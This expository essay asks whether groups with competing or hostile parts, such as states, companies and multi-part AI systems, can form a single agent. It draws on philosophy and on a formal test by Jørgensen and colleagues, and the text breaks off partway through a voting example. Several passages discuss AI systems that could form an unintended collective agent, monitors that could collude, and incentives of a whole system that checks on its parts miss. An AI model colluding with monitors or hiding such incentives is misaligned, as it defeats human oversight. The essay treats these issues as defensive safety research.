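# Can adversarial or competing parts form a coherent agent? States, corporations and AI systems

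## What a group agent is, and what it means for its parts to conflict

A group agent is a group that, as a whole, has goals and beliefs about the world and acts on them. Companies, courts, churches, trade unions and states are the usual examples. People talk about these groups much as they talk about people ("the company wants to enter the Indian market"), the law lets many of them own property and sue, and economists and political scientists often model them as single decision-makers. Yet their members disagree, and some members spend much of their working lives trying to defeat one another. Philosophers and political scientists have long studied how one agent could form from such conflict. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the question, because an AI system can consist of several agents with different goals.

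A state may have two large parties that try to remove each other from office at every election, and each may promise to repeal what the other enacts. Whichever party governs, the state still signs treaties and pays interest on money it borrowed under the other. Similarly, two teams in a company may compete for one development budget, so that any money one gets is lost to the other, and each would be glad to see the other's project cancelled. The company still brings products to market and honours its contracts with suppliers. Is the state one agent, or only two parties that alternate in power? Is the company one agent, or only several teams that share a name? Here, the *whole* is the state or company, and its *parts* are the parties or teams. Writers on AI and formal theory usually call a part that belongs to a larger agent a *subagent*.

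### Three conditions for agency

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed a definition of agency in 2011 that leaves open what an agent consists of. As List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates it, an agent is an entity, within some environment, that has:

- representational states, which encode how it takes things to be (its "beliefs");
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals");
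- a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

List's own example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. In a company, the sales forecasts and accounts function as beliefs, the board's targets function as desires, and the staff supply the capacity to act.

The three conditions do not include cooperation among the parts. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports that List and Pettit consider the conditions necessary and jointly sufficient. If they are, a group that meets them is an agent however badly its members get on. List's 2021 wording, "at least three conditions", is slightly looser, so someone could argue that cooperation should be added.

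People can cooperate without forming a group agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child but can't do it alone, so they form a human chain. They share a goal and help each other reach it. But there is no answer to what the group would have done had the child been on a crumbling cliff edge, or only a guess about what such helpful individuals might have come up with. The people on the beach lack the standing procedures that a company or a club has for making plans in new situations. List says much the same of workers on strike and of villagers who provide a public good together. They cooperate, but the agents are still the individuals.

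List argues that a group can remain an agent even when its members disagree about its direction, and that some of these disagreements may become deep and lasting power struggles. His condition is that social scientists still cannot explain the group's overall behaviour without treating it as an agent. He defends the existence of group agents on the same ground. If the best explanations of what firms and states do have to attribute goals to them, we have a provisional reason to think they really have goals. A struggle could become so severe that the condition fails, and an observer would then explain events better by studying the factions than by treating the group as an agent.

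In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit holds that in practice only a group's dealings with others, direct or indirect, can establish that it is an agent, and that the group agents people recognise can all make contracts and commitments. Treaties and debts are dealings of this kind, so they are evidence that a state is an agent. If one party borrows money while in office and a rival party later repays it, the debtor is the state, not either party.

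### The intentional stance

We can't observe a state's beliefs directly, but we can observe its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as an agent if doing so predicts its behaviour well, an approach he calls the *intentional stance*. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the procedure. The observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

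Suppose a neighbouring country masses troops on the border of the two-party state. An observer who assumes the state wants to keep its territory and believes it is under threat will predict that it will mobilise and call on its allies, whichever party governs. The observer could not predict which minister will speak first or what the opposition will shout. Dennett asks no more than this when the stance is applied to individuals. He notes that it cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though it may support great confidence that the politician will side with the unions against his own party.

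A group passes the test only if treating it as an agent yields predictions that would otherwise be out of practical reach. Without this requirement, everything would count as an agent. Dennett raises this objection himself, using the example of a lectern. One can "predict" that it will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He replies that this gives the observer no new predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, Dennett writes, but how well it would succeed is an objective fact.

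This test matters for groups in conflict because it requires little of their internal workings. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that an observer can predict in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Quarrels among the parts therefore count against the whole only when they spoil the predictions. List accepts the test as evidence, but he thinks that being an agent consists in meeting the three conditions, so on his view an observer could predict a group well and still be wrong to call it an agent. Dennett rules out that error, because for him being predictable in this way is all there is to being an intentional system.

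The test also explains why group agency is usually a matter of degree. Dennett's observer starts by assuming perfect rationality, including the absence of contradictory beliefs, and revises downward as the facts require. When a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs, the observer can't reach a clear and stable interpretation, and Dennett concludes that there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes. The same can happen with states. If the foreign ministry assures an ally that troops will stay while the parliament refuses to fund them, there may be no fact about what the state intends, though the same state may be perfectly predictable about its debts.

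*Coherence* is the degree to which the whole's judgments are consistent, its goals are stable and its decisions are effective in practice. A group can have a lot of it in one field and little in another. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for readers concerned with AI safety, accordingly recommends debating how far it makes sense to treat a system as an agent, rather than whether it will "be an agent". A group can also lack coherence altogether. Pettit imagines three people whose majority votes contradict each other and who all refuse to revise their votes. He says they fail as a group agent and may have to dissolve the group.

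### Grades of conflict

"Conflict" can mean anything from a difference of opinion to civil war, and a claim that is true of one may be false of the other, so it helps to distinguish degrees of conflict.

The mildest conflict is between parts with *different beliefs*. Both parties want lower unemployment but disagree about whether a tax cut would bring it, and better evidence might end the dispute. *Different interests* are harder to reconcile. If one party represents landlords and the other tenants, no amount of evidence about rents will make them want the same law, although some laws might suit both. In *competition*, one part's gain is another's loss, but both follow the rules. Parties compete this way for seats in a parliament of fixed size, and the two teams for a single budget.

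A part commits *sabotage* when it damages the work of another part, or of the whole, to gain an advantage. For example, a team might withhold a fault report so that a rival team's product fails at launch, or an opposition party might block a debt payment it thinks necessary because the government will be blamed. *Refusal of the rules* goes further, as when a party loses an election and will not leave office, or a team keeps spending after the board has stopped its project.

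How much the parts dislike each other has little to do with where they fall on this scale. Parties that hate each other may compete for a century without cheating, while polite colleagues can sabotage each other. The grades differ in how they affect the three conditions for agency. Competition can leave all three intact. Sabotage damages them directly, since hiding a fault report distorts the company's picture of the world and obstructing a payment makes it less able to act on its decisions. When parts reject the rules, there may be no way left to settle which goals belong to the whole. List's remark about power struggles does not distinguish these cases, and one could accept it for competition but doubt it for sabotage.

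### Three senses of cooperation

"Cooperation" also has stronger and weaker senses. In the most demanding sense, *full cooperation*, the parts share a goal and support each other in reaching it. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (Troquard, 2025) quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, in which full-blown cooperation requires a shared collective goal and acting together. *Mutual benefit* is weaker and requires only that every part does at least as well inside the whole as outside it, whatever its goals. Two firms that dislike each other but share a port for its low fees both benefit, though they have no common aim beyond the fees. *Rule-keeping* requires only that the parts accept the procedure and its results, even if they want each other to lose.

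Parts can follow common rules without sharing a goal or all benefiting from staying together. Suppose a wealthy province pays far more into the common treasury than it gets back and would be better off independent, but the constitution provides no way to leave. A regional party wants independence, while a national party wants to preserve the state and take every seat the regional party holds. Both parties still stand in the same elections and accept the results, and the province pays the taxes that parliament sets. An observer can predict the budget and foreign policy of such a state quite well.

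The fact that the province doesn't revolt doesn't show that it benefits from belonging to the whole. It may stay because revolting would be worse than staying. But mutual benefit compares life inside the whole with life outside it, leaving out the harm of fighting to get out. If that harm counted, any whole could make membership "beneficial" by threatening those who try to leave.

Pettit's account of membership fits the example. He holds that human beings form a group agent only if they acquiesce in it, playing the parts the organisation requires of them and accepting that others play theirs. They must do so intentionally, knowing what they are contributing to, but they need not do so voluntarily or even willingly. A worker who signs on because the alternative is starvation can be a full member. This kind of acquiescence is close to rule-keeping and falls well short of full cooperation.

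### How the question entered AI research

Jan Kulveit is one of the AI safety researchers who have pressed the question. His post *Hierarchical Agency*, written as a conversation with the language model Claude, starts from his observation that agents are often composed of other agents, as corporations are of departments and states are of citizens. He admits that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real "superagent" from a number of agents who merely spend time together, and as a working test he applies Dennett's stance to both the whole and its parts.

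Kulveit thinks we lack a mathematical theory of agents inside agents, comparable to game theory's precise treatment of conflict and cooperation between agents. Such a theory should represent the whole and its parts as objects of the same type, which rules out a model in which agents vote and the outcome is a "contract". It should also express beliefs and goals, and describe conflict between levels, which is different from conflict between two parts. His examples are a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts, and a corporation that has the goal of making its employees more loyal.

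He is thinking of single AI models as well as groups. Training might give a model one part that tracks helpfulness to the user and another that tracks harmlessness, and how conflicts between these parts are resolved could shape what the model becomes. Richard Ngo's "coalitional agency", which treats an agent as a coalition of subagents, is a related idea. The post calls for a theory but does not supply one. One reviewer was not fully convinced that the hierarchical frame is important, but agreed that the question of when a system of agents counts as a single agent needs an answer.

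A more immediate worry, raised by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, is that several simpler AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with capabilities and goals that none of them has individually. Whether people should look for this danger only among systems that cooperate depends on whether group agency requires cooperation. Troquard calls it a platitude that full-blown group agency requires full-blown cooperation, a view with affinities to theories of joint intention, which explain group action by intentions that the members share. Jørgensen and colleagues instead ascribe collective agency to a group whenever treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour, even if its members have different objectives, as buyers and sellers in a market do.

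## The argument that members must cooperate, and cases against it

Troquard gives no argument for the platitude that full-blown group agency requires full-blown cooperation. It doesn't follow from List and Pettit's three conditions, though, so it needs some further reason. A natural argument for it runs as follows:

1. A group acts only through its members.
2. The members' actions serve a group's goal reliably only if the members share that goal and support one another in pursuing it.
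3. A group is an agent only if its actions serve its goals reliably.
4. Therefore, a group is an agent only if its members fully cooperate.

The argument is valid. The premise that a group acts only through its members is hard to deny, since a state can't sign a treaty unless an official signs on its behalf. The reliability requirement comes from the definition of agency, because a group that served its goals only by luck would lack the capacity to pursue them. The doubtful premise is that members must share a goal to serve it reliably.

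That premise has some merit, because a member who doesn't share the group's goal contributes only while something else, such as a salary or a threat, makes it worthwhile. In an emergency that no contract covers, that member has no reason to help. The human chain on Pettit's beach works because everyone in it wants the child out of the water, and someone who joined for a fee might let go when the waves got rough.

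### Theories of acting together

Most of the philosophical support for the argument comes from theories of joint action, which try to explain the difference between doing something together and merely doing it at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* introduces the problem with an example from the philosopher John Searle. It starts to rain in a park, and everyone runs to a shelter in the middle. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers performing a piece set in the park. Only the dancers are doing something together. Searle argues that the difference is in their intentions, since each dancer intends to run as part of something that "we" are doing.

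Searle also describes a graduating class at a business school. Each graduate has read Adam Smith on the invisible hand and intends to pursue his own selfish interests, believing that he will do his part to help humanity this way. The graduates have a common aim of a sort, and each believes the others are contributing to it, but nobody would say that they help humanity together. Searle argues that they lack cooperation, which is essential to shared activity.

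Michael Bratman gives a more detailed account of cooperation. Suppose two people each intend that they paint a house together, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. Bratman holds that they don't yet share an intention to paint the house. Each must also intend that their more detailed plans *mesh*, meaning that both plans could be carried out together. The painters must be disposed to adjust their plans if they stop fitting together, so an accidental fit isn't enough. For what he calls "shared cooperative activity", Bratman adds a commitment to mutual support, so that each will help if the other gets into difficulty. Two singers who dislike each other may each intend that they perform a duet together, though neither would help if the other missed a note. Bratman counts their duet as a joint intentional activity, but not as a shared cooperative one.

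Margaret Gilbert treats obligation as central to acting together. When Jack and Sue go for a walk together and Jack strides ahead so fast that she can't keep up, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert explains this by a *joint commitment*, which comes into force only when everyone has openly expressed readiness for it, and which nobody can cancel without the others' agreement. Critics find the ban on leaving unilaterally too strong. On Gilbert's account, participants owe each other certain actions but need not wish each other well, and she thinks these obligations hold even when one person has coerced the other into taking part.

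In his later work, Raimo Tuomela, whose definition of full-blown cooperation Troquard quotes, requires participants to share the group's reasons as well as its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to such requirements: representatives of rival parties can take part in passing a law even when each acts on considerations the other finds unacceptable.

These theories disagree about how much cooperation joint action needs, but on the whole they are not theories of group agents. Searle refuses to posit a group mind whenever people act together, and Bratman describes a structure of individuals' intentions. Gilbert comes closest to a group agent, since she calls jointly committed people a "plural subject". The people on Pettit's beach act together by almost any of these standards, but they still don't form a group agent. Someone could accept everything Bratman says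 about painting a house and deny that a company's departments must relate to each other as the painters do. A theory of joint action supports the argument only if every act of a group agent is a joint action of its members.

### Troquard's formula for assistance

Troquard uses the term "group agency" to mean that a group brings about some result. He wants to know who is responsible when a gang commits a robbery or a consortium launches a spacecraft. He objects that in earlier logics of action, a result achieved by one group either counted as the achievement of every larger group containing it or could never count as the achievement of a larger group. Neither approach fits ordinary judgments about who deserves blame or reward.

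His solution is to look at who helps whom. He draws a group as a network of arrows, each running from one member or subgroup to another that it assists, with every member appearing somewhere in the network. The group brings about a result if all the assistance in some suitable network succeeds. He defines successful assistance by the formula

[i:j]φ = E<sub>i</sub>(A<sub>j</sub>φ → φ) ∧ A<sub>j</sub>φ

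Here φ is a result, such as "the piano is off the floor". A<sub>j</sub>φ means that agent j tries to bring it about, and E<sub>i</sub> means that agent i brings about whatever is in the brackets. In words, i successfully assists j when j tries to achieve the result and i sees to it that, if j tries, the result comes about. When the formula is true, the result occurs, but it may be that neither agent brings it about alone. When three people lift a piano, each tries to lift it and sees to it that it goes up if the other two try.

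Troquard also applies the formula to a failure. In the comic strip *Peanuts*, Lucy holds a football for Charlie Brown to kick and usually pulls it away at the last moment. The formula isn't satisfied because, although Charlie tries, Lucy doesn't make it the case that the ball gets kicked if he tries. She isn't always malicious. In a 1952 strip, she spoils the kick by holding the ball too tightly.

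Troquard's formula is less demanding than his platitude and falls some way short of requiring full cooperation. In the most permissive version of the logic, a group of two satisfies the formula if one member helps the other, even if the helper gets nothing in return. The formula also sets no condition on why a member helps, so an assistant who does it for money, or who hopes the other will fail at everything else, satisfies it as well as a friend does. Troquard adds that a group need not be collectively aware of its goal.

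The formula also concerns one result at a time, so it can't settle whether a group has stable goals or consistent beliefs. In the company with two teams that compete for one budget, the board funds one team, which builds a product, while the other team neither gives nor receives any help. By Troquard's definition, the board and the successful team brought about the product, but the whole company did not, because the losing team isn't in the network. That may well be the right way to assign credit within the company. But a customer with a faulty product will sue the company as a whole, which includes the losing team.

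### Members who do not care about the goal

Ordinary employees are a problem for the premise that members must share the group's goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student in the United States during the space race. The government has increased funding for physics to beat the Soviet Union, and the student has gone into rocket research because of the money. He does experiments and teaches future engineers, but he thinks about his career, family and mortgage, and does not care about geopolitics. If the United States is an agent, he is part of it and his work serves its goal. The encyclopedia uses the example to show that belonging to a larger agent differs from taking part in a shared activity, which arguably does commit participants to its aims.

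The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro calls people like this *alienated participants* and argues that theories of large-scale shared action must allow for them. They do their part of a plan for pay or to avoid penalties, without intending the whole plan to succeed. List and Pettit go further in their 2011 book, allowing that a group agent could exist without any joint intention among its members, although the group agents they mostly discuss do depend on one.

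The student's contribution is reliable because of the arrangement around him. The government pays for results it wants, a supervisor checks his work, and if he leaves, the funding will attract somebody else. A shared goal would be another source of reliability, perhaps a better one, but the argument requires it to be the only one. Group action can also depend on more than relations among the members. The philosopher Brian Epstein points out that a body may be able to act only after a designated outsider, such as a sergeant at arms, has convened it.

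A defender can reply that organisations get more goodwill from their staff than contracts require. When employees "work to rule", doing only what their contracts demand, services often slow down badly. This suggests that an organisation made up entirely of indifferent people would work worse than one whose staff care, but it doesn't show that the organisation would fail to be an agent. Another reply is that somebody must care about the goal, if only the officials who designed the funding programme. That seems right for the space race, but it means that only a few planners need to care, rather than all the members. It also does little to explain a state with two hostile parties, where the planners are the people who are fighting.

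A group can accommodate indifferent members more easily than hostile ones. The student gains nothing if his country loses the space race, whereas each of the two teams in the company gains if the other fails. Suppose that walking together required each of Gilbert's walkers only to do their own part by walking at a certain pace. Jack could do that perfectly while tripping Sue. A group whose members merely do their parts can therefore contain saboteurs, and something must restrain them if the group is to function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction: people can share an activity even when their reasons for joining in are different and incompatible, but they may not be able to if someone's motive is too manipulative, such as doing something with a person in order to control him.

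So alienated participants are counterexamples to the premise that members must share the goal, but they are consistent with a weaker premise that members must not undermine each other's work.

### A group agent without separate members

A different objection is that the argument wrongly describes a group agent as many agents, the members, who must combine into one. Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, denies that group agency has to be social in this sense.

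Her reason comes from a theory of agency in which an agent consists of thoughts and decisions held together by a commitment to *rational unity*, which means resolving contradictions among beliefs, accepting what those beliefs imply, and working out what would be best to do, all things considered. In her view, a human being is not born a rational agent, and the boundary of a body doesn't determine the boundary of an agent. People commit to rational unity for the sake of projects that need it. A project may require unity across a whole human life, part of one life, or parts of many lives. In the last case the result is a group agent.

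Rovane's example is a philosophy department designing its doctoral programme. If its members argued and then voted, the only answer they could give a student who asked why she had to meet some requirement would be that the vote went that way. A responsible department will instead collect all its staff's relevant thoughts and work out what those thoughts jointly support. The resulting reasons for the curriculum are the department's own, and they need not match any one professor's reasoning. When a professor thinks about the curriculum from the department's point of view, that thinking is part of the department's mental life. The professor's other projects belong to a separate agent, which Rovane describes as somewhat smaller than human size. She calls this division *rational fragmentation* and denies that it is a failing.

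If Rovane is right, the department contains no separate, human-sized agents whose cooperation could make it an agent. She allows one possible exception, Rousseau's ideal community, in which every citizen identifies wholly with a common will that exists only to protect the liberty and welfare of each. Because the group's aims are also the members' own, the citizens might remain whole agents while forming a group agent. She thinks this is a poor model for corporations, armies or orchestras. Rovane claims only that the kind of group agent she describes is possible. She says her argument is compatible with none ever having existed, though she suspects that some real groups qualify.

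Rovane doesn't require members to cooperate as separate agents, but she does require unity in their reasoning, which two warring parties would find much harder to achieve. Two professors who loathe each other can be part of the department she describes if they keep their quarrel out of its deliberations and weigh each other's points about the curriculum. If each argues only to defeat the other, and the department decides by counting votes, it lacks the unity she requires of an agent. Someone who thinks a state remains an agent under such conditions has to reject her standard or show that a procedure can supply the unity that the participants don't aim at.

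### Opponents who agree to fight

Searle's own account of conflict is the best reply to cases of open competition. Two boxers in a prizefight each try to knock the other unconscious, but unlike people fighting after an attack in an alley, they have agreed to fight at a certain time, in a ring, under rules, and with a referee, and each needs the other to do the same. According to Searle, they cooperate at a higher level in having a fight, and their hostility takes place within that cooperation.

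The same structure appears at several levels in sport. As Farnam Street, a blog about decision-making, describes it, players on one team compete for playing time but must cooperate closely on the court. Their teams compete for victories but agree on rules, schedules and television contracts, without which there would be no league. The league competes with other leagues for fans' attention. A defender of the argument can say that the two political parties are like the boxers or the teams, because they fight over who governs but cooperate in having a state.

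Whether this reply rescues the claim that group agency needs full cooperation depends on what the boxers share. Some boxers want a good fight and would be disappointed if the opponent withdrew. They share this goal and may even help each other reach it. Others would be delighted to win by default and turn up only because a contract obliges them to. They still fight by the rules, and spectators would see no difference. If the reply is to cover these reluctant boxers too, "cooperating at a higher level" can mean no more than following the rules.

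The regional party that wants independence follows the state's rules even though it wants the state to break up. It is hard to name a higher-level goal that it shares with the national party. Even "settling disputes peacefully" may not be one, since the regional party may keep the peace only because it expects to lose a war. If cooperation requires a shared goal, a state with such a party in it is a counterexample to the claim that members must cooperate. If all rule-following counts as cooperation, the claim is much more plausible, but it no longer excludes groups whose members want each other to lose. A common purpose is then only one possible explanation of why losing parties accept defeat, and the answer depends on their incentives and institutions.

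The boxers also show that following shared rules is not enough to create a group agent. Two boxers follow the same rules for twelve rounds, but the pair is not a third agent that has beliefs about the world and acts on them. The state, unlike the boxers, has a procedure whose results become decisions of the whole. An election produces a government that can tax, borrow and sign treaties on behalf of the losers as well as the winners.

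### Cooperation and conflict as separate scales

Even rule-keeping may be too strict a requirement if it means that no part ever cheats. Biologists face this problem because a living body consists of parts that were once independent and still have partly separate interests. David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed in 2009 that cooperation and conflict should be treated as two separate scales. Both can be high or both low. Two business partners can depend on each other every day while fighting over the profits, and two strangers on a train neither help nor harm each other. Queller and Strassmann reserve the word "organism" for groups whose parts cooperate a great deal and have almost no conflict.

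Genes within one animal do sometimes work against each other. A mouse normally carries two copies of each gene, and each copy has an even chance of ending up in any given sperm. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA called the *t haplotype*, which impairs the sperm that lack it. A male with one copy can pass it on to more than 90% of his offspring. This is sabotage in the terms used here, yet the mouse still finds food and runs from cats as a single animal. The competing genes help build the legs and eyes that they all depend on until the mouse mates.

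Scientific American's *Selfish Genes Also Must Cooperate*, an opinion piece, argues that genes must cooperate to survive, and that anything that damages what it depends on is doomed. This rule has exceptions. The t haplotype persists in wild mouse populations, although mice with two copies typically die before birth or, if male, are sterile. This harm limits the haplotype's spread but doesn't eliminate it.

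These examples fit a weaker claim than Troquard's, that if a group works fairly well as an agent, its parts must cooperate more than they compete. Evolution gives a reason to expect this of bodies. An animal's organs survive or die together, so selection strongly favours organs that cooperate, whereas the members of a society have partly separate fates and face pressure both to cooperate and to compete. The blog post *John Carpenter’s “Planaria”* quotes a related thesis from biology, that major evolutionary transitions, such as the one from free-living cells to multicellular bodies, widened the scale over which cooperation dominates competition. Competition can persist even where cooperation dominates, and the same post presents a definition of the individual based on competition among its cells.

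The softer claim is plausible, but "more" needs a measure, and it isn't obvious what to count. Members of two parties may spend most of their working hours attacking each other and only a few minutes a week approving routine spending. Measured by time, they mostly compete, but the routine votes may be what keeps the courts open and the soldiers paid. What members fight over seems to matter at least as much as how much they fight. The mouse can survive fierce competition among its genes over entry into sperm, but not over whether its heart should beat. Similarly, two parties can oppose each other on nearly every bill without breaking up the state, while a party that has voted with its rival for years can break it by refusing to leave office after losing one election.

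## Testing from outside whether a divided group behaves as one agent

An observer can judge whether a group is an agent by watching what it does rather than counting its internal quarrels, which are a poor guide. Jørgensen and colleagues developed this idea, which comes from Dennett's intentional stance, into a mathematical test. The result depends only on the group's behaviour, so a group can pass or fail whether its members are friends or enemies.

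### Replacing many players with one

The test compares two models of the same situation. The detailed model is a game in the mathematical sense, in which several players make decisions that, together with chance, produce an outcome. Each player has a *utility function*, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the player wants more. The simple model replaces the whole group with a single player that has one utility function.

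Consider again the company whose two teams compete for one budget, and suppose the board always funds the project with the higher forecast profit. In the detailed model, each team wants the money for itself. The simple model contains only "the company", which wants profit. An observer can compare the two as follows:

1. Work out how each member would act, given the rules and what the others do. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly assume *best response*, which means that each player adopts the policy with the highest expected utility for itself, given everyone else's policies.
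2. Decide how to translate outcomes. "Team A gets the money and team B does not" in the detailed model might become "the company makes product A" in the simple one.
3. Decide how to translate interventions, which are changes to a payoff, a cost or somebody's policy. A tariff on a component that only team A uses lowers team A's forecast in the detailed model and the profit from product A in the simple one.
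4. Make the same change in both models and check whether they still predict the same outcome.

The company counts as one agent that wants profit if the models agree after every change that the translation covers, and also when nobody changes anything. In symbols, the requirement is

P(τ(V) after y) = P\*(V\* after ω(y))

Here V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V\* for those of the simple one. The intervention is y, τ translates outcomes, and ω translates interventions. P and P\* are the two models' probabilities for each outcome. If a game has several possible solutions, the models must agree on all of them.

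The interventions make the test informative. A company that has made product A for twenty years may want profit, or its board may like the head of team A. Its record fits both explanations, but they predict different responses to the tariff. The test also detects sabotage without any information about the teams' feelings. If team A can hide the effect of the tariff from the board, the detailed model predicts that team A will keep its funding. The simple one-agent model fails because it predicts that the company will drop product A.

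Kulveit's November 2024 post asked for a theory in which the whole and its parts are the same type of object. This framework partly provides that, because the company in the simple model is a player like any other, and an observer could group several such companies into a larger player. Kulveit also wanted a theory that could express different beliefs at different levels, but the main version of the test does not represent beliefs separately.

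### Goals that explain nothing

Some utility functions make the test useless. If an observer claims that a company values every outcome at zero, no observation could refute the claim, because whatever the company does achieves the highest utility available. The same claim would fit a stone equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a model makes no false predictions only because it makes no real predictions. Dennett's lectern example is similar, since saying that a lectern wants to stay put tells us nothing new about it.

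They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent, which must also follow different policies in at least two versions of its surroundings. A policy is a rule for what to do given what one observes. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but it follows the same policy throughout. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would change policy.

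Non-triviality alone is a modest requirement, since one change of policy satisfies it. A company that dropped product A after a tariff but ignored every other cost would meet the requirement. It would still not count as an agent that wants profit, because an agent's policy must be the best one for its goal in every situation the model covers.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that certain groups are not non-trivial agents, whichever utility function the observer tries (Proposition 16). The result applies when three conditions hold. First, every member's policy stays fixed, whatever happens to the payoffs or to anyone else's policy. Second, the simple model preserves all the information the members act on. Third, every change one can make in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed model.

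The proof compares any two versions of the surroundings. The members have the same policies in both, so they respond to the same information in the same way. The translation preserves all of that information, so the single player that replaces them also has the same policy in both. A non-trivial agent would have to change its policy between at least two versions, so this player is not one.

The condition about information keeps a tester from mistaking a change in a group's inputs for a change in how it decides. Suppose a loan office's clerks approve every request below 1,000 euros and refuse the rest. If more applicants start asking for 1,000 euros or more, the share of approvals falls. A tester whose model recorded only whether somebody had applied, and not the amount requested, might conclude that the office had become more cautious in response to events, even though the clerks were still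 following the same rule.

Proposition 16 does not settle the hard cases, because rival parties and teams do change their tactics when the rules or rewards change. Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition as a first example of this kind of theorem, and suggest that such theorems could help show that AI systems whose job is to check one another have not started to pursue a common goal. Applying them to language models would take some care, because a trained model follows a fixed rule from prompts to replies, even though it can adapt skilfully to what it reads. On one natural way of setting up the game, Proposition 16 would then imply that no group of such models has non-trivial agency, however dangerous their joint behaviour.

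### A learner whose parts want different things

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns from rewards. One common design, the *actor-critic* system, shows how a whole can pursue a goal that neither of its parts has. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the reward the critic predicts for the chosen action, while the critic loses utility in proportion to the square of its prediction error. Neither part is maximising the reward the system actually receives.

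Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a shelf and nothing otherwise. The left corridor leads to the shelf 30% of the time and the right corridor 80% of the time. The critic minimises its error by predicting 0.3 for left and 0.8 for right, and the actor goes right because that prediction is higher. Someone then stacks boxes in the right corridor, and it now leads to the shelf only 10% of the time. The critic lowers its prediction for right to 0.1, and the actor switches to the left. A single agent that cared only about reaching the shelf would have made the same two choices.

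The general proof for two actions is hardly longer. Let s<sub>a</sub> be the probability that action a leads to the state "at the shelf", and let r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>0</sub> be the probabilities of reward at the shelf and elsewhere. The critic's best prediction for action a is

s<sub>a</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + (1 − s<sub>a</sub>)r<sub>0</sub>

This is also the expected reward from action a. Whatever the probabilities are, the actor therefore picks the action that a reward-maximising agent would pick, and the one-agent model passes the test.

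The result settles a puzzle about incentives. The actor's utility depends only on its action and the critic's prediction, so analysing the actor alone suggests that it has no incentive to influence the state of the world. The critic only makes predictions, so it has no such incentive either. Yet the system as a whole seems to have an incentive to bring about states that yield reward. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that one could also model the pair as a single agent, but they gave no argument for it, and Jørgensen and colleagues supply one. Checking each part of an AI system separately for dangerous incentives can therefore miss an incentive of the whole.

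The actor and the critic have different goals, but these hardly conflict, and the proof assumes that the critic's predictions are exactly right. Real critics learn from limited experience and can overrate an action, in which case the actor will choose it and the system will lose reward. An actor that could raise the critic's predictions directly would serve its own goal by doing so, but it would make the critic less accurate and reduce the reward. The pair behaves as one agent in the model partly because the actor cannot interfere with the critic.

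### Friends who fail and opponents who toss coins

A group can also fail the test when its members share exactly the same goal. Suppose two offices each choose between an old and a new filing system. Each office gets a utility of 2 if both choose the new system, 1 if both choose the old one, and 0 if their choices differ. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new system. But when both offices use the old one, neither gains by switching alone, so under best response they may keep it permanently. The detailed model has two solutions and the simple model has only one, so the two offices do not count as one agent.

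The two offices do count as one agent if they reason differently. Jørgensen and colleagues define *first mover rationality*, in which each player chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice. Each office then picks the new system because it expects the other to follow. In practice a phone call would probably solve the problem, but the model doesn't include communication. Whether a group is an agent can therefore depend on how its members reason and communicate as well as on what they want.

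A review of Kulveit's post covers the opposite case, in which two players have directly opposed goals. The reviewer sketched a simpler test that examines one decision rather than responses to interventions. A decision shows *intent* if some combination of beliefs and a utility function would make it strictly better than every alternative. Requiring "strictly better" rules out trivial utility functions, such as a constant one, which makes all decisions equally good.

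Suppose two players can each show heads, show tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. Considered separately, each can have a good reason to do so. They might be playing *matching pennies*, in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the first player believes her opponent will foresee whichever side she chooses and show the other, only tossing gives her a chance of winning, so it is strictly best for her. Similar beliefs make it strictly best for her opponent.

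The pair as a whole can have no such reason to toss. Two tosses produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time. Whatever utilities the pair attaches to these results, its expected utility from tossing is their average, and at least one result is at least as good as that average. The pair could get that result for certain by showing the right faces. Tossing is therefore never strictly best for the pair, so the players have individual intent but no joint intent. If both had shown heads, they would have joint intent as well, because showing heads would be the best choice for a pair that wanted two heads.

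A group that acts at random can still have goals. Guards who vary their patrols to confuse a burglar have a good joint reason to do so. The reviewer's definition can allow for this by treating the burglar as part of the world that the guards have beliefs about. The coin example has no outsider, so the players can surprise only each other. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic, but it illustrates how conflict can lead members to act in ways that make sense as moves against each other but may serve no purpose of the group as a whole.

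### Three citizens and three voting rules

The coin tossers have no procedure that turns their dispute into a joint decision. With a procedure, the same disagreement may or may not yield an agent, depending on the rule. Consider a country of three citizens that must choose a level of pollution q. Each citizen's utility is

aq − q²

where a is higher for people who gain more from polluting industries. A citizen's utility is highest when q is half of a. If the three values of a are 2, 6 and 10, the citizens' favourite levels are 1, 3 and 5.

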